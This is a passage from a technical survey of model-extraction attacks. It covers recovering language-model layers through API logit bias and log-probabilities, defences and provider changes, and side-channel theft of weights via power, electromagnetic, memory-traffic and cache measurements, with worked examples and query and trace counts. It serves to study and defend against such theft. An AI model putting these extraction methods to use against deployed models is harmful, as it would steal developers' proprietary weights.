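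Fitting the ellipse is impractical for large models. At a width of 4,096, it requires about 8.4 million complete outputs, compared with slightly more than 4,096 for the basic attack. The computing time also grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, accurately fitted the ellipse for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. With sixth-power growth, fitting it at a width of 4,096 would take 69 billion times as long.

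If the developer stores every weight in 4 or 8 bits, an attacker might have another way to identify the exact matrix, because only one version of *W*·*G* should consist entirely of values that the format allows. Carlini and colleagues note that searching for this version is NP-hard in general, though particular cases could be easier.

### Direct access to an inner block

An attacker who could query an inner layer directly would get much further, as Shi and Fu show for gated feed-forward blocks. Each unit in these blocks has two lists of incoming weights, *a* and *b*. For an input *x*, it passes *a*·*x* through a smooth activation function and multiplies the result by *b*·*x*. The function has no sharp bends to search for, so Shi and Fu measure its curvature, which gives candidates for the direction of each *a* but not its length or sign.

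They obtain those by querying the block at an input x and at −x. Suppose *a*·x = 2 and *b*·x = 3. With SiLU, a common smooth activation, the unit gives 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x. The sum is 6, which is 2 × 3, and the difference is 4.57. If *a* had the opposite sign, the sum would be −6 but the difference would still be 4.57. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the sizes of the weights without knowing their signs, and then use the sums to find the signs.

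This method, run in 64-bit arithmetic, recovered blocks from six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, with median output errors below 0.001%. Those runs covered all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. A run on a complete block of Google's Gemma-3-1B had a median error of 0.5%. The 4.6% error mentioned earlier came from running the first Qwen block in 16-bit arithmetic, where only 2.2% of the recovered weights exactly matched the stored ones.

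Each block required between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries, which would take from 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query. Public interfaces do not offer the direct access these queries need, so the result is more relevant to services that split a model between machines and might expose the inputs and outputs of a single block.

### Defences at the interface, and what they cost users

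Removing logit bias is the simplest protection against last-layer recovery. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because the company had never offered logit bias. Removing it would take away a way for honest customers to keep answers to a fixed format, steer their style or block unwanted words. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still let customers block words and would also stop the attack.

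Withholding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias is a weaker defence. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed reveals the gap between its logit and the highest one. The best such search that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that raises the number of queries needed to recover the last layer from about 100 million to 1.5 billion. They calculate that any search of this kind would need at least about half as many queries as theirs. Customers who use log-probabilities to judge a model's confidence would also lose them.

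A provider can instead allow either feature but not both in the same query. This forces the attacker to use the slower search and has little effect on most customers, who are unlikely to need both at once.

Rounding the probabilities does little to hide the width if the rounding errors are small. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with Hermann Weyl's 1912 theorem that adding errors to a table of numbers cannot move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the errors. In the toy model, errors whose largest singular value is 1 would leave the second singular value at 5.8 or more and raise the third to at most 1, so the drop would still be obvious. Carlini and colleagues similarly found that storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to their recovery of its width.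 Rounding coarsely enough to hide the drop would also make the probabilities less useful to everyone else.

Deliberate noise can be larger than rounding errors, but Boyle and colleagues show that several obvious kinds fail:

- If the provider adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat each prompt and average the results. In their tests this began to defeat the noise at around 40 repetitions.
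- Adding the same fixed noise to every answer shifts all the outputs together, so the number of directions in which they vary stays the same.
- Multiplying each answer by its own random factor keeps it in the original subspace. With factors between 1 and 11, this badly damaged the answers of Mistral-7B, an open model, and did not impede the attack at all.
- Sorting the noise so that the likeliest tokens receive the largest amounts preserves the ranking of tokens. The sorted noise turned out to have a low-dimensional structure of its own, which revealed Mistral-7B's width even without the logits.

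Boyle and colleagues propose calculating the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated responses doesn't remove it, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider reshapes the logits with a function that preserves their order, which makes the noise less likely to change the top token. Boyle and colleagues report that this withstood every attack they considered and kept the quality of the answers high. These results are encouraging, but the tests concern attempts to find the width, and customers would still receive altered probabilities. *Let Them Steal*, a 2026 paper on model extraction more broadly, concludes that stronger perturbation also harms honest users in other defences that alter outputs, which makes such defences hard to deploy where quality matters. It also describes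 schemes that leave the answers alone but make each query require more computing time, including for honest users.

Rate limits would have to stop an attacker from learning *h* or more logits for any one prompt. A limit based on the model's real width would reveal the width, so the provider has to choose the number independently. The provider also has to keep a record of every customer's queries. An attacker can spread the work over many accounts unless the provider pools those records, and pooling them creates a privacy risk. A provider could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as one prompt arriving thousands of times with different biases. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded similar detectors built for earlier attacks.

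Developers can also change the model. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise, which made the model's width look like 1,024 instead of 768 to an attacker. They scaled the columns to have little effect on predictions. Splitting the last layer in two with a nonlinear step between the parts would block the attack itself, but the extra layer would be very large. Other architectures avoid the narrow last layer, though a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

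### What providers changed

Carlini's team told the affected providers about the attack in December 2023. According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI still accepts a logit bias, but the bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it.

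*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that some interfaces had deprecated logit bias by June 2025, but that it had not disappeared. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that two of OpenAI's interfaces still let users work out any token's log-probability by using logit bias. By July 2026, according to Boyle and colleagues, the major models no longer accepted the specific queries used in the fast, cheap version of the 2024 attack, though a slower search might still recover full logits. Whether the slower search works on a particular model in late 2026 depends on whether its provider still offers logit bias.

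Log-probabilities can leak smaller details even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify the number format of a model's logits from just 20 log-probabilities, obtained in a single query. Every log-probability is a logit minus the same constant, so they look for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 into numbers the format can represent. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and 16-bit logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An attacker learns from this how much rounding error to expect in the scores, but doesn't learn any weights.

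## Can power use and radio emissions reveal weights?

An attacker who sends queries sees the effect of an inner weight only after all the later layers have acted on it. An attacker with physical access to the device can measure its power use or radio emissions at the moment the chip uses that weight, and so could in principle recover the weights of inner layers. This is difficult because the attacker must detect a change of a few bits amid the activity of the whole chip.

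### From changing bits to a signal

A chip holds each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves a small electric charge, which takes a little current, while keeping a bit the same takes almost none. The current the chip draws therefore varies with the number of bits changing at each moment. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that current in a wire produces a magnetic field, and that fluctuations in the current send electromagnetic waves into the surroundings. An attacker can measure the current directly or record the field with a nearby probe.

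Engineers call the recording of one run a trace. To recover weights from traces, the attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the numbers in the calculation. Most attacks on networks base this rule on either the Hamming weight of a number, which is how many of its bits are 1, or the Hamming distance between two numbers, which is how many of their bits differ. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that signals usually follow the Hamming weight when a value travels between parts of a chip, and the Hamming distance when a new value overwrites an old one in a register, a small store for numbers in use.

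### Testing guesses with correlation power analysis

Cryptographers introduced correlation power analysis in 2004 to recover secret keys. The attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every candidate value of one weight, they work out what the chip would compute for each input and use the leakage model to predict the signal. They calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest correlation. Researchers track an attack's progress by the rank of the true value, where rank 0 means no wrong candidate has a higher correlation.

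Suppose a chip multiplies its input by an unknown weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker tries the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. These are the products in binary, with the number of set bits in brackets:

| Input | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 10 (1) | 11 (2) |
| 2 | 10 (1) | 100 (1) | 110 (2) |
| 3 | 11 (2) | 110 (2) | 1001 (2) |
| 5 | 101 (2) | 1010 (2) | 1111 (4) |

If the signal follows the Hamming weight, the attacker can tell a weight of 3 from 1 or 2, but cannot tell 1 from 2. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so weights 1 and 2 produce the same number of ones for every input, and trying more inputs would not help.

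Now suppose the chip adds the product to a running sum that starts at 1, and the signal follows the number of bits that flip. The new sums are as follows, with the flips in brackets:

| Input | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (2) | 11 (1) | 100 (2) |
| 2 | 11 (1) | 101 (1) | 111 (2) |
| 3 | 100 (2) | 111 (2) | 1010 (3) |
| 5 | 110 (3) | 1011 (2) | 10000 (2) |

All three weights now give different patterns. If the true weight is 1 and each flip adds 2 units to a background of 10, the attacker measures 14, 12, 14 and 16. The correlation is 1 for weight 1, 0.71 for weight 2 and 0 for weight 3. The attacker doesn't need to know the background or how much each flip adds, because neither affects the correlation.

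Real traces also contain noise from everything else on the chip. The random error in a correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so ten times as much noise requires about a hundred times as many traces.

A network layer suits this method because the chip builds up each weighted sum in steps. It calculates *w*₁*x*₁, then adds *w*₂*x*₂, then *w*₃*x*₃. An attacker who has found *w*₁ can calculate the first partial sum and use it to test candidates for *w*₂. In their attack on 16-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues considered only values between −5 and 5, of which there are about 35,000. Nine weights therefore take 315,000 tests, compared with about 10⁴¹ if the attacker guessed all nine together. After finishing a layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs to the next. As in the query attacks, mistakes in one layer can cause mistakes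 in recovering the next. The attacker must also know the architecture and the order in which the software adds up the products.

### Measurements that reveal only the architecture

Maia and colleagues used a $3 magnetic sensor to infer a neural network's architecture. They placed it within millimetres of the power cable of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. The GPU finishes one operation before starting the next, and the signal drops sharply in between. Each type of operation produces a signal with a recognisable shape. They trained a separate neural network to label these shapes and estimate the size of each layer, then adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

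The recovered sequence of operations exactly matched the original in 40 of 64 test networks, some of which had hundreds of operations. The attacker needs to record the GPU processing only one batch of inputs, without knowing what it contains. But they need a similar GPU to practise on, and accuracy fell when the practice GPUs were much newer than the target.

This signal depends on the type of operation, not the values being processed, so it reveals no weights. Maia and colleagues trained their reconstructed networks from scratch on the same images as the originals, and the reconstructed networks were almost as accurate. A thief without the training data would have only the architecture, which could still serve as the starting point for correlation power analysis.

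### Weights on microcontrollers

*CSI-NN* (2019), by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, was the first attack to recover weights in this way. They measured radio emissions from microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors, running at 20 and 84 million cycles per second. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues credit them with showing how to recover the architecture and weights of fully connected and convolutional networks. They add that attacks in this line of research have generally covered only toy examples or, at most, the first two layers of a larger network.

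*CSI-NN* also recovered weights to limited precision. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) tried to recover all 32 bits of a weight. A floating-point number is like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent (the power of two), and the rest give the fraction. Thirty-two bits allow about four billion patterns, and neighbouring values differ by less than one part in eight million.

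Fillo and colleagues built their leakage model from measurements of a board they could program themselves, rather than assuming a fixed one. They recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights and learned what the signal looked like for each number of set bits in a product. They then searched for the unknown weight in stages. They started with a coarse search over 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the leading bits of each product, then searched the best regions more finely, and finally compared individual 32-bit values.

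The true weight was 1.43, and the coarse search returned 1.43, its negative, and its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth. The ambiguity from the toy case recurs here because halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent. The complete attack found the exact 32 bits in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and always succeeded with 263 or more.

These numbers come from very favourable conditions. Fillo and colleagues recovered one of the network's 67 weights, which the chip used in the first multiplication of every run. All the trials drew on the same 5,000 recordings of that weight. They attacked the same board that they had studied, so the experiment did not test how well the learned signals carry over to another copy of the chip. The software also carried out each multiplication as a series of integer instructions, so the signal could appear at several moments. The result shows that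 full precision does not in itself prevent an attacker from recovering a weight, but it does not show how to recover a whole network.

### Weights on a graphics chip

A GPU is a much noisier target. It runs hundreds or thousands of parallel calculations, called threads, whose timing varies from run to run. BarraCUDA was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU. Horvath and colleagues targeted two versions of Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for cameras, drones and robots, after removing the heat sinks to get close enough to the chip. They practised on a device with known weights to learn when each partial sum appeared in the trace, then attacked a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier of realistic size.

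On the older Jetson, which used 16-bit weights, the researchers list 9,564 extracted parameters from two layers. Some needed as many as 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days, aligning them took one or two more, and the calculation took six minutes per weight. On the newer Jetson, which used 8-bit weights, they list 316 extracted parameters from one layer. These needed 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million.

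Horvath and colleagues could not continue into deeper layers on the newer device because its instructions multiply four weights by four inputs and add the results in a single step. An attacker would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, from 4.3 billion combinations. The first layer did not have this problem because only one of the four inputs was in use. In a deeper layer, an attacker could try to choose pictures that set three of the four inputs to zero, but the researchers did not show that this works in practice.

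Two further conditions made the task easier than a real theft. The networks were untrained and had random weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attack also used the true values of the earlier weights when testing each new one, so mistakes could not accumulate. Qaiss and colleagues, who were in touch with the BarraCUDA researchers, say the BarraCUDA results are consistent with a simulated attack that got 86% of first-layer weights and 76% of second-layer weights exactly right. "Extracted" here therefore probably does not mean that every weight was correct.

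Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Kraken and the matrix units of modern GPUs

BarraCUDA attacked general-purpose cores, but large models usually run on Tensor Cores, units in newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first to recover weights from Tensor Cores. In its target, each instruction multiplied a weight by 16 different inputs at once. Kraken's leakage model predicts the total number of flips in all 16 results, whereas BarraCUDA's would predict the flips in one and treat the other 15 as noise. Kraken can therefore use a larger share of the measured signal to test each guess at the weight.

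Horvath and colleagues tested this on a two-layer convolutional network with 8-bit weights, running on the newer Jetson. The first layer has 32 grids of 3 × 3 weights, and they recovered all 288 weights. They set three of every four inputs to zero, so they only had to guess one weight at a time, from 256 possible values. The experiment did not include the second layer.

Kraken gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of traces needed to recover weights, in the same paragraph and without explaining the difference. It contrasts this with the "millions of traces" that BarraCUDA required. That is fair for BarraCUDA's 16-bit weights, but its 8-bit weights also took 300,000 on average. For weights of the same size, the average has therefore either fallen to a third or stayed the same. An unchanged average would still be some progress, since Kraken attacked more parallel hardware at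 a clock speed almost 50% higher.

A larger gain may come from using several moments in the same trace. Because a convolutional layer reuses each weight across the picture, one run computes many partial sums that depend on that weight. Horvath and colleagues added the measurements from two or three such moments, squared the total and compared it with the combined prediction. With three moments, the true value of one weight reached rank 0 after about 10,000 traces, at most a tenth of either average. They show this for only that weight and stress that finding a good position for the probe still matters most.

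They also tried to measure a language model from a distance. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, ran on a desktop graphics card, with an antenna 100 cm away behind a sheet of glass. The recording clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. To look for weights, they recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input. They targeted one weight in each of the query, key and value matrices and assumed the attacker already knew seven others in the same sum, which left 5,106 candidates.

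The true weight ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key matrix and 12th for the value matrix. A random ordering would put it at around rank 2,500 on average, so the emissions almost certainly carried information about the weights. But the attack identified only one of its three targets, even with most of what surrounded them already known. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical. They add that metal shielding would block it and that masking or shuffling the calculations could hinder an attacker at close range.

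Language models pose a further problem for the attacker, even at close range, because they convert each token into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker cannot set three inputs out of four to zero. According to Horvath and colleagues, an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They leave to later work the question of how those units add up partial sums.

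### Can an attacker recover a whole network?

All these experiments stop after a layer or two. Qaiss and colleagues used simulations to test whether the method would work on complete, trained networks. Their simulated attacker knows the architecture and can read the exact number of set bits or bit flips at every step. They recovered the weights one after another, so any mistake carried over into later guesses, and then measured how well the copied network classified images.

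| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000, for equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000, for equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The attempt on ResNet-18 failed in its next-to-last layer after 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Depth appears to matter far more than the number of weights, since ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11. Within VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are limited evidence for an exponential law, but the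 number clearly rises with depth.

The comparison with AES is a little unfair to the network attack. An attacker can recover the AES key from the first round of the cipher alone, and the first layer of a network is also fairly easy to recover in the simulation. However, the gap is much wider if the attacker wants the exact weights. With 150,000 noiseless traces, Qaiss and colleagues still had errors in the 8-layer network.

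#### Rounding makes different weights look the same

A network multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight produces only a slightly wrong sum, and rounding may then erase the difference, whereas a cipher scrambles its data so thoroughly that a slightly wrong key produces a completely different result.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a weight is 0.5 or the next 16-bit number, about 0.5005. With a running sum of 8 and an input of 1, the new sum should be 8.5 or about 8.5005. But 16-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so the chip stores 8.5 in both cases. Even with a perfect measurement, the attacker cannot distinguish the two weights using that input and needs another for which the stored sums differ.

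Inputs that distinguish a weight's true value from its nearest neighbour become rarer as the sum grows. For the first weight in a sum, Qaiss and colleagues found that the two values gave the same result for about a quarter of inputs, because products are rounded as well as sums. For the second weight the share was about half, and for weights late in a long sum it approached 100%. The longest sums in the 8-layer network have more than a thousand terms.

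As in the toy case, counting bit flips (Hamming distance) worked better than counting set bits (Hamming weight). The attacker needed 5,000 traces instead of 20,000 to copy the 8-layer network accurately.

#### Deep layers see less varied data

Correlation can distinguish between candidate values for a weight only if the weight's inputs vary. An image classifier gradually discards the differences between pictures, since it must give thousands of different dog photographs the same label. ReLU also sets many values to zero. As a result, some weights in the deep layers of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 received so few distinct inputs that collecting more traces did not help.

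Qaiss and colleagues found two ways to make the inputs more varied. One is to feed the network ordinary pictures. Earlier attacks often used random numbers, which produced more errors in almost every layer, especially the deep ones. The other again relies on the reuse of weights across the picture. The attacker can calculate the inputs at every position from the layers already recovered, then choose the position where they vary most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded when it chose the position for each weight, but failed when it used one fixed position.

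The simulation also suggests that random networks may be a poor test. When Qaiss and colleagues drew weights evenly from −5 to 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values inside the network grew until they exceeded what 16 bits can represent. With a common default setting, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the deep layers received almost constant data, and recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. Results from a random network, whether success on the first layers or total failure on the deep ones, are therefore weak evidence of how well recovery would work on a trained network.

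#### What noise adds

In the simulation, the signal is a count of at most 16 flips. When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4, they needed about 200,000 traces to copy the 8-layer network accurately, instead of 5,000. They needed about 400,000 when the standard deviation was 8, and 800,000 were not enough when it was 16.

Researchers estimated the noise in a real measurement by reproducing the BarraCUDA experiment in simulation and raising the noise until the success rate matched that of the real experiment, which gave a standard deviation of 850. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 at that noise level, without using the true values of earlier weights. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.74% of the weights in the second layer.

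The figure of 850 is an indirect estimate based on one laboratory's measurements, and Kraken's better leakage model and combined moments should make the same noise less damaging. Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point arithmetic and acknowledge that networks using integers may be easier to attack. Kraken's target and many other small devices use 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so neighbouring weights would not merge in the running sum, but deep layers would still lack variety and an attacker would still have to guess several weights at once. Until someone runs the same full-network test on an integer model, the simulation is strong evidence against recovering 16-bit networks by this method and weaker evidence about 8-bit ones.

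Attackers have worse prospects against large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 transformer layers, and Qaiss and colleagues consider their techniques unlikely to scale to such models. Data-centre GPUs also contain many more processing blocks than a Jetson. BarraCUDA raises the possibility of covering them with several probes at once, which would cost more.

### Easier targets than a complete set of weights

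The attacker may not need exact weights. The copy of the 8-layer network made from 5,000 traces contained many small errors, yet it matched the original's accuracy of 84%. It also worked as well as the original for making slightly altered pictures that the original misclassifies. Rounding prevents exact recovery but also makes it less necessary, because it can remove the effects of small errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the partial sums returned to their correct values within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors by turning both correct and incorrect negative numbers into zero.

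Some errors are large but easy to repair. If all the inputs to a sum are positive, reversing the sign of every weight in it changes only the sign bit of each partial sum. This shifts the count of set bits by a constant one, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the attack can recover every weight with the wrong sign. In two of the copies of the 8-layer network, this happened to an entire output, and the copy consistently misjudged one category of picture. An attacker with a few labelled pictures can spot the bad category and flip the signs back.

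Partial recovery also has some value. The attacker can tell where the method starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the rest. They can keep the layers before that point and train the others on their own data. In tests on all three networks, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures this training needed.

These arguments considerably reduce the requirements for a successful attack in a noise-free simulation. They matter much less at the estimated noise level of a real GPU, where the attack already fails in the first layer and recovers little that could be used to build an approximate copy.

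Horvath and colleagues point out that LoRA adapters are another potential target. Adapters are small compared with the base model, but the one described earlier has 13 million weights, more than ResNet-18. At BarraCUDA's speed of six minutes per 16-bit weight, the calculations would take about 150 years on one machine, though an attacker could divide them among many. The adapter's weights are also spread throughout a deep network that accepts only text. Horvath and colleagues tested individual weights of Llama's own matrices and did not extract an adapter.

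Query attacks have to infer from the network's final answer which hidden unit has switched. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) instead uses electromagnetic measurements to find out whether an individual ReLU unit is active. This requires distinguishing two states of a unit rather than thousands of candidate weights. As Qaiss and colleagues describe it, the attack then applies the mathematics of critical points, and can do so for networks that are not fully connected.

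This could fill a gap in the label-only attacks. The 2025 Eurocrypt experiments used switching data taken from the network's internal state, but an attacker with a probe might be able to measure the switching instead. The combined method still relies on critical points, so it suits a camera's image classifier better than a language model.

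## What do memory traffic, shared caches and memory faults reveal?

Most networks are too large to fit on the processor that runs them, so the processor fetches weights from separate memory chips and writes intermediate results there for later layers. Someone who taps the wires between the processor and memory may see the address, size, direction and timing of every access. Encrypting the data hides its contents but not this pattern. In a survey of attacks on neural-network chips, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker who can reach only the external memory and the data bus from one who can attack the chip itself.

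Memory access patterns reveal a network's architecture much more readily than its weights. A layer normally performs the same multiplications in the same order whether a weight is 0.5 or −3, so changing the weight changes neither the addresses accessed nor the amount of data transferred. Weights leak when the hardware handles some values differently, for example by skipping zeros, or when the attacker can access the data itself.

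### Layer sizes from memory accesses

For a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units, a chip that uses two bytes for every number reads 2,000 bytes of inputs and 1,000,000 bytes of weights, then writes 1,000 bytes of outputs (excluding biases). An observer who knows the precision can work out both layer sizes from these totals, and can confirm from the 500,000 weights that every input connects to every unit. The observer can also tell when the next layer starts, because the chip begins to read addresses that it has just written.

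Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) used such patterns to reconstruct convolutional networks running on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks. Convolutional layers are more ambiguous, since different shapes can produce the same traffic. One layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, takes 256 grids of 13 × 13 numbers and applies 384 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of every grid. A layer with fewer but larger grids, and filters that move two positions at a time, would look identical:

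| | Actual layer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 |
| Weights | 3 × 3 × 256 × 384 = 884,736 | 6 × 6 × 64 × 384 = 884,736 |
| Outputs | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 |
| Multiplications per output | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 |

Timing can't distinguish the two layers, because they need the same number of multiplications. But the previous layer must have produced grids of the right shape, which rules out many combinations. For the whole of AlexNet, Hua and colleagues narrowed the possibilities to 24 structures. When they trained these candidates, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, so an attacker with training data could do the same and keep the best one.

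The researchers also tested SqueezeNet, a smaller network in which some outputs skip ahead to a later layer. These shortcuts are visible in the memory traffic because the chip reads earlier outputs again. The traffic was consistent with 329 possible structures, or nine assuming the designers repeated the same building block throughout, as designers of large networks usually do. Three passes over the training data were enough to identify poor candidates, whereas SqueezeNet's original training took about 70.

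*CSI Neural Network* (2018), the preprint of the CSI-NN study described earlier, reports that Hua and colleagues took their measurements through a hardware Trojan, a spying circuit they had added for the purpose. This leaves open how easily an attacker could tap the memory of a commercial device.

Later attacks need less information or work on more complicated chips. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) uses only a record of how busy the memory bus is over time. One program finds the boundaries between layers in this record, and a second classifies each layer's dimensions. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) deals with chips that keep and reuse data, so the traffic no longer directly matches the size of a layer. It recovers the structures of four image networks, including AlexNet and the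 object detector YOLOv2. Neither method recovers the values of the weights.

### Matrix sizes from a shared cache

On a cloud machine, an attacker may be able to run a program on the same processor as the victim's, without physical access to the hardware. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) showed in *Cache Telepathy* that such a program can use the shared cache to learn the approximate dimensions of the victim's matrices. Fast matrix multiplication software divides matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public or easy to work out, so the attacker can estimate the dimensions by counting the blocks.

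Yan and colleagues counted them with two standard techniques. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means the victim has used that part of the cache. Flush+Reload works when the attacker's and victim's programs share a copy of some code. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache and checks later whether it has come back. If it has, the victim has run it.

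An attacker can work out the architecture directly from the dimensions of the matrices. A fully connected network uses one matrix multiplication per layer, and the weight matrix has one row for each input to the layer. For a convolutional layer, the software copies each patch of the input into a column of a matrix, so the AlexNet layer above gives columns of 2,304 numbers. If the attacker has counted 256 filters in the previous layer, dividing 2,304 by 256 gives 9, which means 3 × 3 filters. If the previous layer had 64 filters, the result would be 36, which means 6 × 6 filters. An attacker watching the cache can therefore distinguish the two shapes that looked identical in the memory traffic.

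Yan and colleagues reduced the possible architectures of VGG, another image classifier, from more than 10³⁵ to 16 when it ran on the OpenBLAS library. The attack targets general-purpose processors, which cloud services widely used for inference in 2018. The attacker must run code on the same chip as the victim and have studied the victim's software library. The attack reveals only the architecture, because the order in which the software processes the blocks doesn't depend on the numbers in them.

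### How compressed traffic exposes weights

Some accelerators leave zeros out of their memory traffic, so the amount of traffic depends on how many ReLU units are active. Hua and colleagues found that this leaks information about the weights themselves, even if the chip encrypts everything it writes. The attacker has to choose the inputs and observe the writes, but doesn't need to see the reads.

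A unit with one input, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −0.2 computes ReLU(0.5x − 0.2). At x = 0.3 the sum is −0.05, ReLU returns zero and the chip sends nothing for this unit. At x = 0.5 the sum is 0.05 and the chip sends a value. The attacker can keep halving the interval between an input that produces traffic and one that doesn't. Starting from 0 and 1, ten halvings locate the critical point, x = 0.4, to within 0.001.

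At the critical point the weighted sum is zero, so 0.4w + b = 0 and the ratio of bias to weight is −0.4. The scale remains unknown, because a unit with a weight of 5 and a bias of −2 also switches at 0.4. Its outputs are ten times as large, but the number of nonzero values is the same.

This is the signature that query attacks recover from bends in the output, but the traffic also reveals the weight's sign, which Carlini and colleagues needed an exhaustive search to find in wide layers. The weight is positive if the traffic rises as x increases past 0.4 and negative if it falls, as in a unit with a weight of −0.5 and a bias of 0.2.

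Not knowing the scale of a layer's weights does little to stop a thief from building an equivalent ReLU network, because the next layer's weights can compensate. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so the thief needs the network's actual outputs to determine that layer's scale.

A chip that discarded small nonzero values as well as zeros could also leak the scale, if the attacker controlled the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, the example unit would start sending values at x = 0.6 instead of 0.4. The extra 0.2 of input raises the sum by 0.1, so the weight must be 0.5.

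In a real layer, the attacker sees the combined traffic of many units. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, one pixel usually contributes to nine outputs of each filter, through nine different weights. A pixel in the corner of an unpadded picture contributes to only one output, so the attacker can start there and find that one weight. The next pixel involves the known weight and a new one, and the attacker can predict when the known weight will cause a switch. To tell the filters apart, the attacker also needs to know which outputs each write belongs to, for example from its address.

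The leak depends on zero pruning, the practice of skipping zeros, which *CSI Neural Network* calls a very specific operation to attack, though one that is more common with ReLU. The smooth and gated activations in most current language models seldom produce an exact zero, so an attacker would learn little about their weights by counting zeros. The finding matters more for cameras and other devices that run ReLU image classifiers on low-power chips. Hua and colleagues conclude that protecting such a model requires hiding the access pattern as well as the data. Sending the same amount of data every time would do that, but it would lose the saving that zero pruning provides.

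### Pruned networks

Developers can also remove weights permanently by pruning, which sets the least useful weights to zero during or after training. A sparse accelerator then stores and fetches only the rest. If pruning removes 90% of the 884,736 weights in the AlexNet layer, about 88,000 remain, and the observer can no longer infer the layer's shape from the volume of weights fetched. *SparseLock* (2023) reports that the earlier attacks on memory patterns do not work on pruned or compressed networks for this reason.

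HuffDuff, an attack that Yang, Nair and Lis published in 2023, uses two other clues to overcome the problem. *NeuroPlug* (2024) explains the first, the boundary effect. A convolutional layer performs fewer multiplications at the edge of an image because part of the filter extends past it.

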